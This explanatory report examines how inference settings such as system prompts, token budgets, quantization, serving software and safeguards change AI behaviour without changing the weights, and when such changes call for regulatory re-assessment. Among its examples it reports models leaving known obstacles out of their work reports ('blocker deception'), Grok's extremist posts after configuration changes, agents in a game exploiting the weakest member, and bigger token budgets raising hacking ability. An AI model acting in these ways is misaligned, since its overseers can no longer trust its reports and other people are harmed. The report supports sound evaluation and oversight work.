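# Inference configuration changes and the regulatory re-assessment of AI systems

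## What can change while the weights stay the same

A large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The model's behavior also depends on the instructions it starts from, the amount of computation it may use on an answer, the documents and tools it can access, the precision of its arithmetic, and the filters on its output. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", and a deployed model's inference configuration is everything other than the weights that determines how it produces and acts on its outputs.

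Organisations change this configuration often, since doing so is usually far cheaper than training. But some of these systems have had to pass a formal assessment, under a law or the developer's own safety policy, and an assessment describes the system as it was at the time. Someone therefore has to decide which later changes require a new assessment. A new line in a prompt, or a cheaper way of running the same model, is easier to overlook than retraining, and the model keeps the same name.

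### A hospital assistant and its settings

Stanford Medicine runs an assistant called ChatEHR for its clinicians. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat window inside the electronic health record where a doctor can ask about a patient's history. The hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. Stanford also runs seven "automations", fixed combinations of prompt and data that each do one job, such as finding inpatients who might be suited to hospice care. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, the automations account for 60% of use and the chat window for 40%. The hospital buys its models from outside vendors and pays per request, so nearly everything it can change itself is configuration.

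Four parties may control the settings of a system like this: the developer that trained the model, the hosting company that runs it on its computers (often the developer itself), the deployer that puts it to use, and the user. The table shows the usual division of control, though individual products depart from it.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any user input | Deployer; the developer in its own products |
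| Sampling settings | Govern how far chance enters into the choice of each word | Deployer, within what the hosting company offers |
| Reasoning effort | Sets how much inference compute goes into an answer | Developer for the default; deployer or user may override it |
| Context length | Limits how much text the model can take into account at once | Developer for the ceiling; deployer for how much of it to fill |
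| Retrieval sources | Supply documents or records at the moment of the question | Deployer; users sometimes choose among them |
| Tools and scaffold | Let the model search, run code, keep memory or work in steps | Deployer or the maker of the application |
| Decision thresholds | Turn a score into an action, such as rejecting a job applicant | Deployer or the maker of the application |
| Quantization | Lowers the precision of the model's numbers to save memory and time | Hosting company, or whoever runs an openly released model |
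| Serving software | Schedules requests and carries out the arithmetic on particular chips | Hosting company |
| Model routing | Sends each request to one of several models | Deployer or hosting company |
| Safeguards | Filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, restrict access | Developer, hosting company and deployer, each at its own point |

Stanford chose ChatEHR's system prompt by comparing three versions written by its team. The team tested each version by asking the model five questions about each of ten patient records. A physician scored the 150 answers, giving one point for an accurate and complete answer, half a point for an incomplete one and nothing for a wrong or unhelpful one. The chosen prompt instructs the model to rely only on the notes provided and to say when they do not contain the answer.

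Sampling settings change how likely a language model is to pick each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Before each token, the model gives every candidate a raw score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives the probability of token v as exp(s(v)/t) divided by the sum of exp(s(w)/t) over all candidates w, where s is the score and t is the "temperature". If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5, and the figure approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. A deployer can set such values only where the hosting company exposes them. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents use tools, fixed the seed (the number that starts the random draw)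 wherever possible to make runs repeatable, but Anthropic's interface had no seed setting.

In ChatEHR, the router picks a model according to the length of the patient's record in tokens. When the record exceeds that model's context window, the software splits it into chunks, processes them in parallel and combines the results. Users choose which data sources to load and over what period. Two doctors who type the same question about two patients may get answers from different models by different procedures, without having chosen either. The hospital can see when this happens because all traffic to the models passes through its own gateway, which handles authorization, logging and monitoring in one place, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe Secure Medical AI Platform*.

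Changing the threshold for flagging a case can matter as much as changing the model. The hospital designed its screen for surgical-site infections to miss few cases, accepting many false alarms, and its target is for a trained reviewer to confirm only 10% of what the screen flags. A hospital with fewer reviewers could set a stricter threshold without changing the weights, but it would miss more infections.

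The layers nearest the hardware are the least visible to a deployer. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that serving engines translate a model's operations into instructions for specific chips, and that how they do this can alter numerical results even when the model file is unchanged. Verma (2026) adds in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that prefix caching, which reuses computation on text that several requests share, can change what the model writes. At the other end of the system, a safety filter may block an answer, rewrite it or make the model try again, which is why Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a deployed system can behave quite differently from the same model tested alone.

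Giving users control over a setting also doesn't mean they will use it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium, because long thinking made the program appear frozen. Users could raise it again with a command. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, most users stayed on medium even after the company added startup notices and a visible selector. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. Meanwhile, a bug in another update was discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour at any point. On April 16 Anthropic also added an instruction to the system prompt to write shorter text, which lowered the score on one of the company's evaluations by 3%. Users complained for weeks that the model had got worse, but its weights had not changed,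 as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports.

### Changes that last and changes that vanish

An instruction that a doctor types into ChatEHR affects one conversation, but the same instruction affects every user's conversations if an administrator puts it in the system prompt. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) provides terms for describing this difference. It describes 48 ways of adapting a trained model by six properties: mechanism (what changes), goal, data required, persistence of the change, scope within the model's structure, and type of model.

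How long a change lasts matters most here. Retraining and similar methods change the weights permanently or cumulatively. For changes that leave the stored weights as they were, the taxonomy has three labels. "Version-persistent" changes are maintained by an organisation from one session to the next, such as a production system prompt or the collection of documents from which a system retrieves. "Session-ephemeral" changes, such as a user's own prompt or an extra round of reasoning, end with the request or session. "Transient" changes temporarily alter the model's internals while it runs. Activation steering, for instance, adds a direction to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour one way.

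One technique can carry two of these labels. The passage a system retrieves for a question is gone when the session ends, but the collection it came from remains for the next user, so Afdideh and colleagues advise documenting persistence in the model separately from persistence in the system. In their example of a bad change-log entry, a hospital fine-tunes its model on recent data "to improve performance and incorporate new clinical guidelines". An auditor cannot tell from this whether the guidelines went into the weights or into a searchable collection. Rewritten in the taxonomy's terms, the entry records two changes, a small trained add-on beside a frozen base model and an updated collection of guidelines.

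The right label depends on how an organisation makes the change, not only on which technique it uses. The taxonomy lists extra inference compute as session-ephemeral, which is right for a user who asks for more thought on one hard problem. A default that reaches every user for a month is different, and Afdideh and colleagues allow that an ephemeral effect may be "functionally persistent" when an operator applies it across all sessions. The Claude Code default was a change of this kind. They also exclude output filters, moderation and human review from the taxonomy, but say that this is not a judgement on whether such controls matter to regulators. The question of persistence applies to these controls too, since a filter that a company relaxes for all its customers is a lasting change to the system.

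### Two borderline cases

Quantization is hard to classify as a change that leaves the weights the same, because it stores them at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. But 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so the software has to move each weight to a nearby value that it can still represent. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* treats this as only a change in numerical representation. Its experiments run one checkpoint (one saved set of weights) at three levels of precision and count the model as the same throughout. Afdideh and colleagues class the lower-precision copy as a "compressed artifact", which assessors may have to treat as a derivative of the original. Both descriptions are accurate, because nobody has retrained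 the model, but the weights it computes with are no longer the ones that were tested. Cesarano and Monperrus add that the copy usually goes by the same name as the original, so a deployer who records only the name has not recorded the precision.

Replacing the model behind an unchanged interface is awkward for the opposite reason. The weights change, perhaps all of them, but the deployer sees the same product name at the same address. Cesarano and Monperrus recall a well-known test in which GPT-4 had to identify prime numbers. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog and no earlier version to go back to. Nobody outside the vendor could have told whether new weights, a new hidden prompt or a new setting was responsible. A deployer in that position has tuned its prompts, thresholds and filters to a model that is no longer there, so restoring all of its own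 components would not restore the system it tested. Any rule that makes deployers answer for changes has to account for model replacements that the vendor knows about but the deployer cannot see.

### What the earlier assessment covered

Nobody can say whether a change matters without saying what it is a change from. The assessed baseline is the exact system, settings and purpose to which an earlier assessment applies. Verma calls the results of running a model "conditional measurements", and the phrase fits assessments too. When Stanford's executives approved the wider release of ChatEHR in August 2025, they had before them a pilot in which summaries contained on average 2.49 claims that the patient's record did not support. That figure belongs to the prompt, the models, the data sources and the users of July 2025. (A sample from the months after release gave 2.33.)

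The baseline should include the system's purpose, because the same configuration can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Afdideh and colleagues give the example of retrieval, which may have quite different regulatory consequences in customer support than in clinical decisions. Where users or a router choose some of the settings, the baseline also has to cover a range, such as a list of models, a list of data sources and a maximum record length.

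Recording a system's full configuration is difficult. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its owners re-indexed the documents, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt. Speed and error metrics look normal, and unless each request carries a record of the versions that produced it, no one can tell which change caused the decline. They propose an equivalent of a software lockfile, a single specification that pins every component to an exact version or a dated snapshot and states which components belong together. A deployer can write such an entry for a vendor's model but cannot enforce it, because the vendor alone decides what it serves.

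### Four responses to a change

Once a change to the baseline is known, an organisation can respond in four ways. It can run an internal test. When a vendor updates or withdraws a model, Stanford's team reruns the benchmark for each automation that depends on it and uses the results to decide what to do next. After its problems in the spring, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The organisation can also update its record so that the documentation matches what is running. Afdideh and colleagues recommend this even for routine changes such as a quarterly refresh of clinical guidelines. It can notify a regulator, without necessarily asking permission. Or it can carry out a full re-assessment, which is a new formal judgement that the changed system meets its requirements.

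Some rules let the provider re-assess its own system. Even then, a re-assessment differs from an internal test, which produces evidence the organisation may use or ignore, because it ends in a conclusion about compliance for which somebody is answerable.

Much of the disagreement about configuration changes comes from confusing different kinds of review. Suppose a hospital's lawyer says that every new system prompt needs "review", and an engineer replies that this would stop the work. The lawyer may mean an afternoon of benchmark tests, while the engineer is thinking of a new submission to a regulator. Until both say which they mean, they cannot tell whether they disagree about which changes need the most demanding kind of review.

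Three sets of rules call for such responses to changes. Afdideh and colleagues observe that existing change-control frameworks do not always make clear how to treat an updated prompt or document collection. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use in recruitment, to pass a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that they meet its requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into many systems.

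In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and some changes to that software require a new submission to the agency. A manufacturer can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which specifies changes the manufacturer may make later and which the FDA authorises along with the device.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish safety frameworks that set out when they will evaluate a model for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it must then have. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but legislators have started to write parts of them into law.

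## How much configuration changes alter capability and safety

The choice among these four responses depends on how much difference a change can make. The best evidence comes from experiments that hold the weights fixed and vary one setting. Companies' accounts of their own incidents are weaker evidence, because several things often changed at once and outsiders usually have only the company's word that the weights stayed the same. Some of the changes studied had very large effects, while others, including some expensive ones, had almost none.

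### Larger token budgets

The most detailed measurements, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), concern inference compute. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens per task than most published tests allow. The limit was 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and a model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

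The researchers ran long attempts and recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first reached its best score, rather than rerunning it at every budget. If a model solved a problem after 2 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure on a budget of 1 million and a success on a budget of 5 million. Every point on the resulting curve comes from the same runs, so differences in weights, prompts or tools cannot explain why one point is higher than another.

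The table shows the average gain McFadyen and colleagues found when they went from the usual published budget to the extended one. Where published budgets vary, the largest is the baseline.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
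| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Answers in medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way, so its exact size means little. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small mostly because the comparison starts from published tests that already allow millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the same two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A developer whose system passed its assessment at 16 million tokens could probably double the budget without much consequence, but one whose assessment stopped at 1 million could not assume the same about a tenfold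 increase.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the benchmark's usual small budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

The scoring also overstates how well the models perform, because it counts an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, while a real user usually sees one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models tended to reach a good answer and then make it worse by revising.

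An assessor can judge whether a higher budget would matter from the slope of the score curve where the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3. This gives the number of points that a tenfold increase would add at that rate. For example, a model that goes from 40% to 43% when its budget doubles is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. They count anything under 1 point as weak growth. All six models tested on TerminalBench were above that threshold at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises at 50 million.

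A model's performance can stop improving with extra budget for different reasons. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off with much of the task undone, apparently because the task was too hard for it. The much stronger Mythos Preview also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps. Where much of the task remains undone, a better model might use the same extra budget very differently.

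### Hacking tasks

The clearest safety-relevant shifts are in hacking ability. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

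AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months when the budget stayed at 2.5 million tokens. The larger budget raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14, nearly three doublings, without training a new model. At the estimated rate, the same increase would take about thirteen months.

The extra computation was not especially expensive either. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

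Longer exercises gave a similar result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular technical skill to obtain these gains. But on a simulated industrial control system, even the most recent models completed fewer than two of seven steps on average.

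Despite these measurements, there are reasons to keep a standard budget. AISI retains the 2.5-million cap for its time-horizon series because without it the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models comparable, but deployers cannot learn from the capped results what a model could do with a larger budget.

More computation may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs of security agents and works out what would have happened if each had stopped after spending $0.80. It reports that the larger budget of the full runs raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, though very unevenly, and brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. The comparison between budgets is clean because the model and the run are the same, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule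 about attack and defence.

The effect of a token budget is also unlikely to stay constant as vendors replace their models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors. If a deployer found last year that extra tokens made no difference, that result may not hold for a newer model.

### More attempts instead of longer ones

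An operator can also use a budget for repeated attempts. Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on all five main benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25.2 points when the software showed the model whether its answers were right, and 9.3 points when it did not. A deployer who connects a model to something that checks its answers, such as a test suite, may therefore increase its capability without changing the token limit.

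*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long sessions with many separate ones. If an operator runs ten times as many independent attempts and keeps the best, that attempt will beat the best of the smaller set ten times out of eleven, a gain of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. This gain is a standard for judging a single long session. All four agent systems tested kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but their gains eventually fell below that standard, after which starting new sessions was more efficient than extending one. A limit on session length alone is therefore a poor measure of how much inference compute a system has.

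### Reasoning effort in medical advice

Longer reasoning can make a system safer as well as more capable, though this depends heavily on the model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 variants on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then saw the same case with a clinician's reasoning attached. In the misleading version, the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might choose, some of them harmful.

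Working alone, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its lists without reasoning and 82.5% with more reasoning. Misleading advice lowered the rate by 10.4 percentage points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Most of the benefit came from the first increases in reasoning, with little difference between medium and high.

Other models did not follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points when given misleading advice, with no consistent relation to how much it reasoned, and Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed at either its low or its high setting. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points in its "instruct" variant and 3.9 in its "thinking" variant, but the two variants have different weights, so the comparison is not reliable evidence of what happens when only a setting changes.

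A hospital that turned off reasoning in GPT-5 to save money would get a less accurate assistant that is also easier to mislead. If it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting from high to low, it might notice very little difference.

The largest reduction in harm came from a different use of computation. Lopez and colleagues ran each simulation 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the share of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions, as judged by expert raters, that models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. For suggestions that could cause severe harm, it fell from 41.0% to 9.7%. The researchers found no consistent link between longer reasoning and less repetition of harmful advice across the model families, though a reader could easily think otherwise because the paper's abstract attributes the filter's reductions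 to "inference-time scaling".

The filter has drawbacks that these percentages don't measure. The hospital would have to pay for twenty answers to get one, and majority voting can discard a good suggestion that a model makes only occasionally.

### Instructions

Short instructions can lower performance in ways that ordinary testing misses. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. Anthropic found a 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only afterwards, when its engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did.

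The lower default for reasoning effort, another cause of that spring's complaints, had also seemed reasonable in internal tests. It slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks, but customers disliked the trade once they used it. In its account, Anthropic doesn't specify how much of the dissatisfaction came from the lower default, the new instruction, or the bug that discarded earlier reasoning.

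Instructions can have much more visible effects on conduct. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt. In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the language model, which had made the bot pick up extremist views from users' posts. On xAI's account, neither incident came from a change to the model's weights.

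Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, instead interpret the South African claims as a deliberate attempt to make Grok promote Musk's politics. Outsiders have largely had to rely on xAI's explanation of the cause, and neither incident offers a controlled comparison. Still, both accounts describe the same model producing very different political statements after somebody changed how it worked.

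Ball and Hackemann rate controls applied while a model is running, including system prompts, as easy to modify with little computation or expertise. They call these changes superficial, in contrast to retraining. Superficial changes are easier to undo, but they can do a good deal of harm before anyone undoes them.

Instructions can also be an easy way to correct a model's behavior. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to the developer's system card, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing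 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

However, the improvement is specific to Codex. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra does not automatically get OpenAI's instructions with the model, so it cannot assume the same rate of omissions. It would also have to notice if a later edit to its own prompt removed an instruction that had been reducing omissions.

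Configuration changes can also improve how models handle medical advice. Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly telling GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading advice. The models still benefited from correct advice. This takes less computation than running every case twenty times, but the clinician or the software must tell the model about the uncertainty.

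### Rules for groups of agents

When several AI agents work together, the rules they operate under are also part of the configuration. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) examined the rule that decides who bears the loss when a group fails. Three agents each hold some resources and choose how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fall short, the game eliminates the poorest agent, the richest, one at random or one chosen by vote, depending on the rule. Under a fifth rule, the game eliminates no one until the last round, when a shortfall eliminates everyone.

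Suppose that the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach it together. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, the richer two can contribute nothing at first, let the poorest agent be eliminated, and meet the target later. The rule makes this strategy workable even though nobody has instructed them to exploit the weakest member.

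Chen tested commercial models as released and changed only the clause of the prompt that stated the rule. Across 33,924 games and 228 combinations of resources and targets, changing that clause shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9% of its agents, and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58%.

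Another test changed the wording of a one-round game with GPT-5.1 but not the payoffs. Naming the agent who would bear the loss raised the rate of targeted elimination from 22% to 81%. Leaving the name out gave less protection over repeated rounds, because the agents inferred the hidden rule from who was eliminated.

This is a stylised game, and elimination from it harms nobody. The nearest equivalents in a working system are rules about which agent to shut down, slow or deprive of its budget after a failure, and Chen's percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. The dependence on the model does carry over, so an organisation that tested its coordination rules with one model and then switched to another would have reason to test them again, even if the rules were unchanged.

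### Scaffolds, serving faults and access

A new scaffold can seem to make a model more capable when part of the improvement comes from speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on TerminalBench. With OpenAI's models and the default time limit, Codex scored much higher than Terminus-2. Most of the gap closed when the researchers extended the limit to as much as 32 times the default. An assessment that used a slow scaffold and a short time limit may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model will perform when either one changes.

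Faults in the serving software are harder to study because nobody plans them and they often affect only some requests. In September 2025 Anthropic described three bugs that had degraded Claude's answers that summer, all in the infrastructure around the model's weights. One sent some requests to servers configured for a longer context window. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the compiler that translates the model's operations for the chip, could make the software skip the most probable next token.

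The 2026 bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning was no easier to catch. Anthropic reports that it passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated internal experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Evaluations can be misconfigured too, and OpenAI had to revise GPT-6 Astra's published HealthBench values because of such an error.

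Published evidence shows that the configuration of safeguards and access limits matters, but not how much. OpenAI reports strong results for GPT-6 Astra at turning software flaws into working attacks, but notes that they reflect a special access tier, Daybreak Blue, and "not the default production configuration". Ordinary customers should not expect those results, and assessors should not treat the customer version as evidence of what the model can do with the restrictions lifted.

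### Which changes can cross a safety-relevant line

A safety threshold is a limit that an assessor has decided a system should not cross, such as a rate of missed infections or a level of hacking ability. A configuration change can push the system past the threshold if its effect is larger than the margin found in the assessment. AISI gives a hypothetical example in which a model succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in some risk assessments. The same 25-point increase might not matter if the model had started far below the threshold.

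More inference compute can plausibly have this effect on hacking, mathematics and other long tasks in which a model can test its own work. System prompts can have it on conduct, where the line may concern what a system says to the public or whether it reports its failures honestly. Coordination rules had this effect in Chen's game, and similar rules may have it wherever agents can shift losses onto one another. Relaxing safeguards has it almost by definition, because safeguards exist to keep a capable model from doing certain things and are part of the reason it was judged safe. The effect of changing a decision threshold can also be shown without an experiment, as Stanford's screen for surgical-site infections illustrates.

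A larger token budget usually matters little once performance has levelled off for that model and task. Switching between reasoning settings may also matter little for a model like Gemini 3 Pro in Lopez's cases, and a 3% drop on one coding evaluation is unlikely to cross a safety line unless the system was already close to it. These judgements depend on measuring the effect, because the size of the edit is a poor guide to it. An extra 14 million tokens per attempt raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by 0.3 points, while naming one agent in a rule nearly quadrupled the rate at which the others targeted it.

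## Testing whether a configuration change matters

To measure the effect of a change, a tester runs the old and new configurations on the same cases and compares the results. The procedure has six steps:

1. Record both configurations in full.
2. Name the claims in the earlier assessment that the change could affect.
3. Decide in advance how much worse the system may get on each claim.
4. Run both configurations on the same cases, repeatedly if the answers vary.
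5. Check subgroups and rare, severe failures separately.
6. Release the change to a few users first, and keep a way back.

Suppose a hospital wants shorter answers from an assistant that summarises patient records, so it adds a line to the system prompt. Although the edit takes only a minute, the hospital may need thousands of test cases to find out whether the assistant now leaves out a drug allergy slightly more often.

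### Recording the configurations and naming the claims

The record should cover the weights and every layer of the configuration. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) also proposes separate version numbers for the marking rubric and the judge, because a stricter judge raises the measured failure rate even when the service has not changed. Each new configuration should be compared with the assessed baseline, not just the previous version, because small losses can otherwise add up unnoticed.

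A change made for one product can affect others that share its inference engine. *RTP-LLM* (2026) describes how Alibaba, which runs many models on one engine, tests for such effects. When engineers change a shared component, they choose what to retest based on which models, number formats and hardware layouts depend on it. They test more widely before a production release.

The tester then has to work out which claims are at risk. The hospital may have found earlier that its assistant rarely makes statements the record doesn't support. That finding is worth rechecking, but the more obvious danger with shorter answers is that they leave something out. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of cases covering core tasks and past failures. The team reruns the set whenever the model version, prompt templates or retrieval ranking changes,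 or after a major update to the documents. It looks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and increased bias, and ignores differences in wording.

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a claim precise enough to test. A company accepts a new version of its customer-support system only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a severe failure, such as materially wrong advice. The claim specifies the users, the unit of counting (one conversation), the severity and the limit. In the example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the new version yet. More testing might bring the bound below the limit or show that the true rate is above the limit.

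### Fixing the tolerance first

A tolerance is the largest loss an organisation will treat as immaterial. If the tester chooses it after seeing the results, almost any result can pass.

Published claims about quantization suggest that few people choose a tolerance beforehand. An August 2026 audit, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), examined 16 claims from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was as good as the original or nearly so. None stated a numerical tolerance set in advance, and ten used words such as "negligible" with no number attached. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks it concerned, so outsiders could not redo the comparison.

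Singh doesn't conclude that any of the claims is false. Eleven of them included enough information to judge the size of the test behind them, and Singh calculates that ten of those tests were large enough for a tolerance of 2 percentage points. The sample is also too small to represent the whole field.

Companies that serve regulated industries have a stronger reason to write down their tolerances. MasterControl, which sells quality-management software to life-sciences companies, treats every change of inference engine, hardware type or model version as a change to a validated system. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026) describes Runway, the company's internal tool for testing such changes. Engineers list the acceptance limits in a versioned file and mark each one as critical, a warning or for information. A run fails if it misses any critical limit, such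 as the time within which 95% of requests must finish.

Runway uses AIPerf, an open-source program from the chipmaker NVIDIA, to take the measurements, then compares them with the limits. It stores the result of the comparison together with the engine settings and the version of the limits. An auditor can then look up, two years later, which limits applied when the company released a change.

To save time, Runway reuses a stored result when a new request matches it, but it does not compare the engine's own settings when matching. Engineers who change those settings have to give the run a new experiment name, or they could get the old configuration's results. Because results are reused, each combination of settings normally has only one measurement, so Akre and colleagues treat small differences as indicative.

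In Runway's tests, the TensorRT-LLM engine processed 35% more than vLLM with one request at a time, but vLLM was 19% ahead with 100 requests at once. A test at the wrong load could therefore favour the wrong engine. In another comparison, the team attributed a 2.55-fold gain in throughput to a single scheduler setting. All of these measurements concern speed and cost. Akre and colleagues leave the quality of answers out of scope and call a performance test "necessary but not sufficient".

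### Why an unchanged average can mislead

The average score can stay the same after a configuration change even when many answers change, because newly wrong answers cancel out newly right ones. Churn is the share of questions whose answers switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Singh measured churn in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in the average score was 2.2 points. The two averages were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had switched in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so the compressed model could be worse for users who depend on the first 34 even though its average score was the same.

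Churn, the share of answers that switch between right and wrong, is weak evidence of harm because some of it occurs even when nobody has changed anything. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model twice with the same command and found churn of 1.3%. With different serving software or hardware, it was 2.4% to 2.8%. Rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic build up differently when the order of operations changes, which can change some answers even at a temperature of zero. None of these variations lowered accuracy by more than chance would explain. Even an 8-bit version of the model, with churn of 8.7%, had no measurable loss of accuracy.

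Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions that one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the change does no harm on average, a switch is equally likely to go either way, so b should be distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

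The test detected a loss of accuracy from a change that a team could easily have approved. Kübler and colleagues left the model's weights alone but ran its attention calculations, and the cache that supports them, at 8 bits. Accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points, with churn of 9.0%. About 1,240 answers became wrong and 1,040 became right. If each changed answer had been equally likely to go either way, at least that many would have become wrong only about once in 60,000 tries. If the researchers had treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, the margin of error would have more than doubled and the loss could have been mistaken for noise.

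### Keeping the test software fixed

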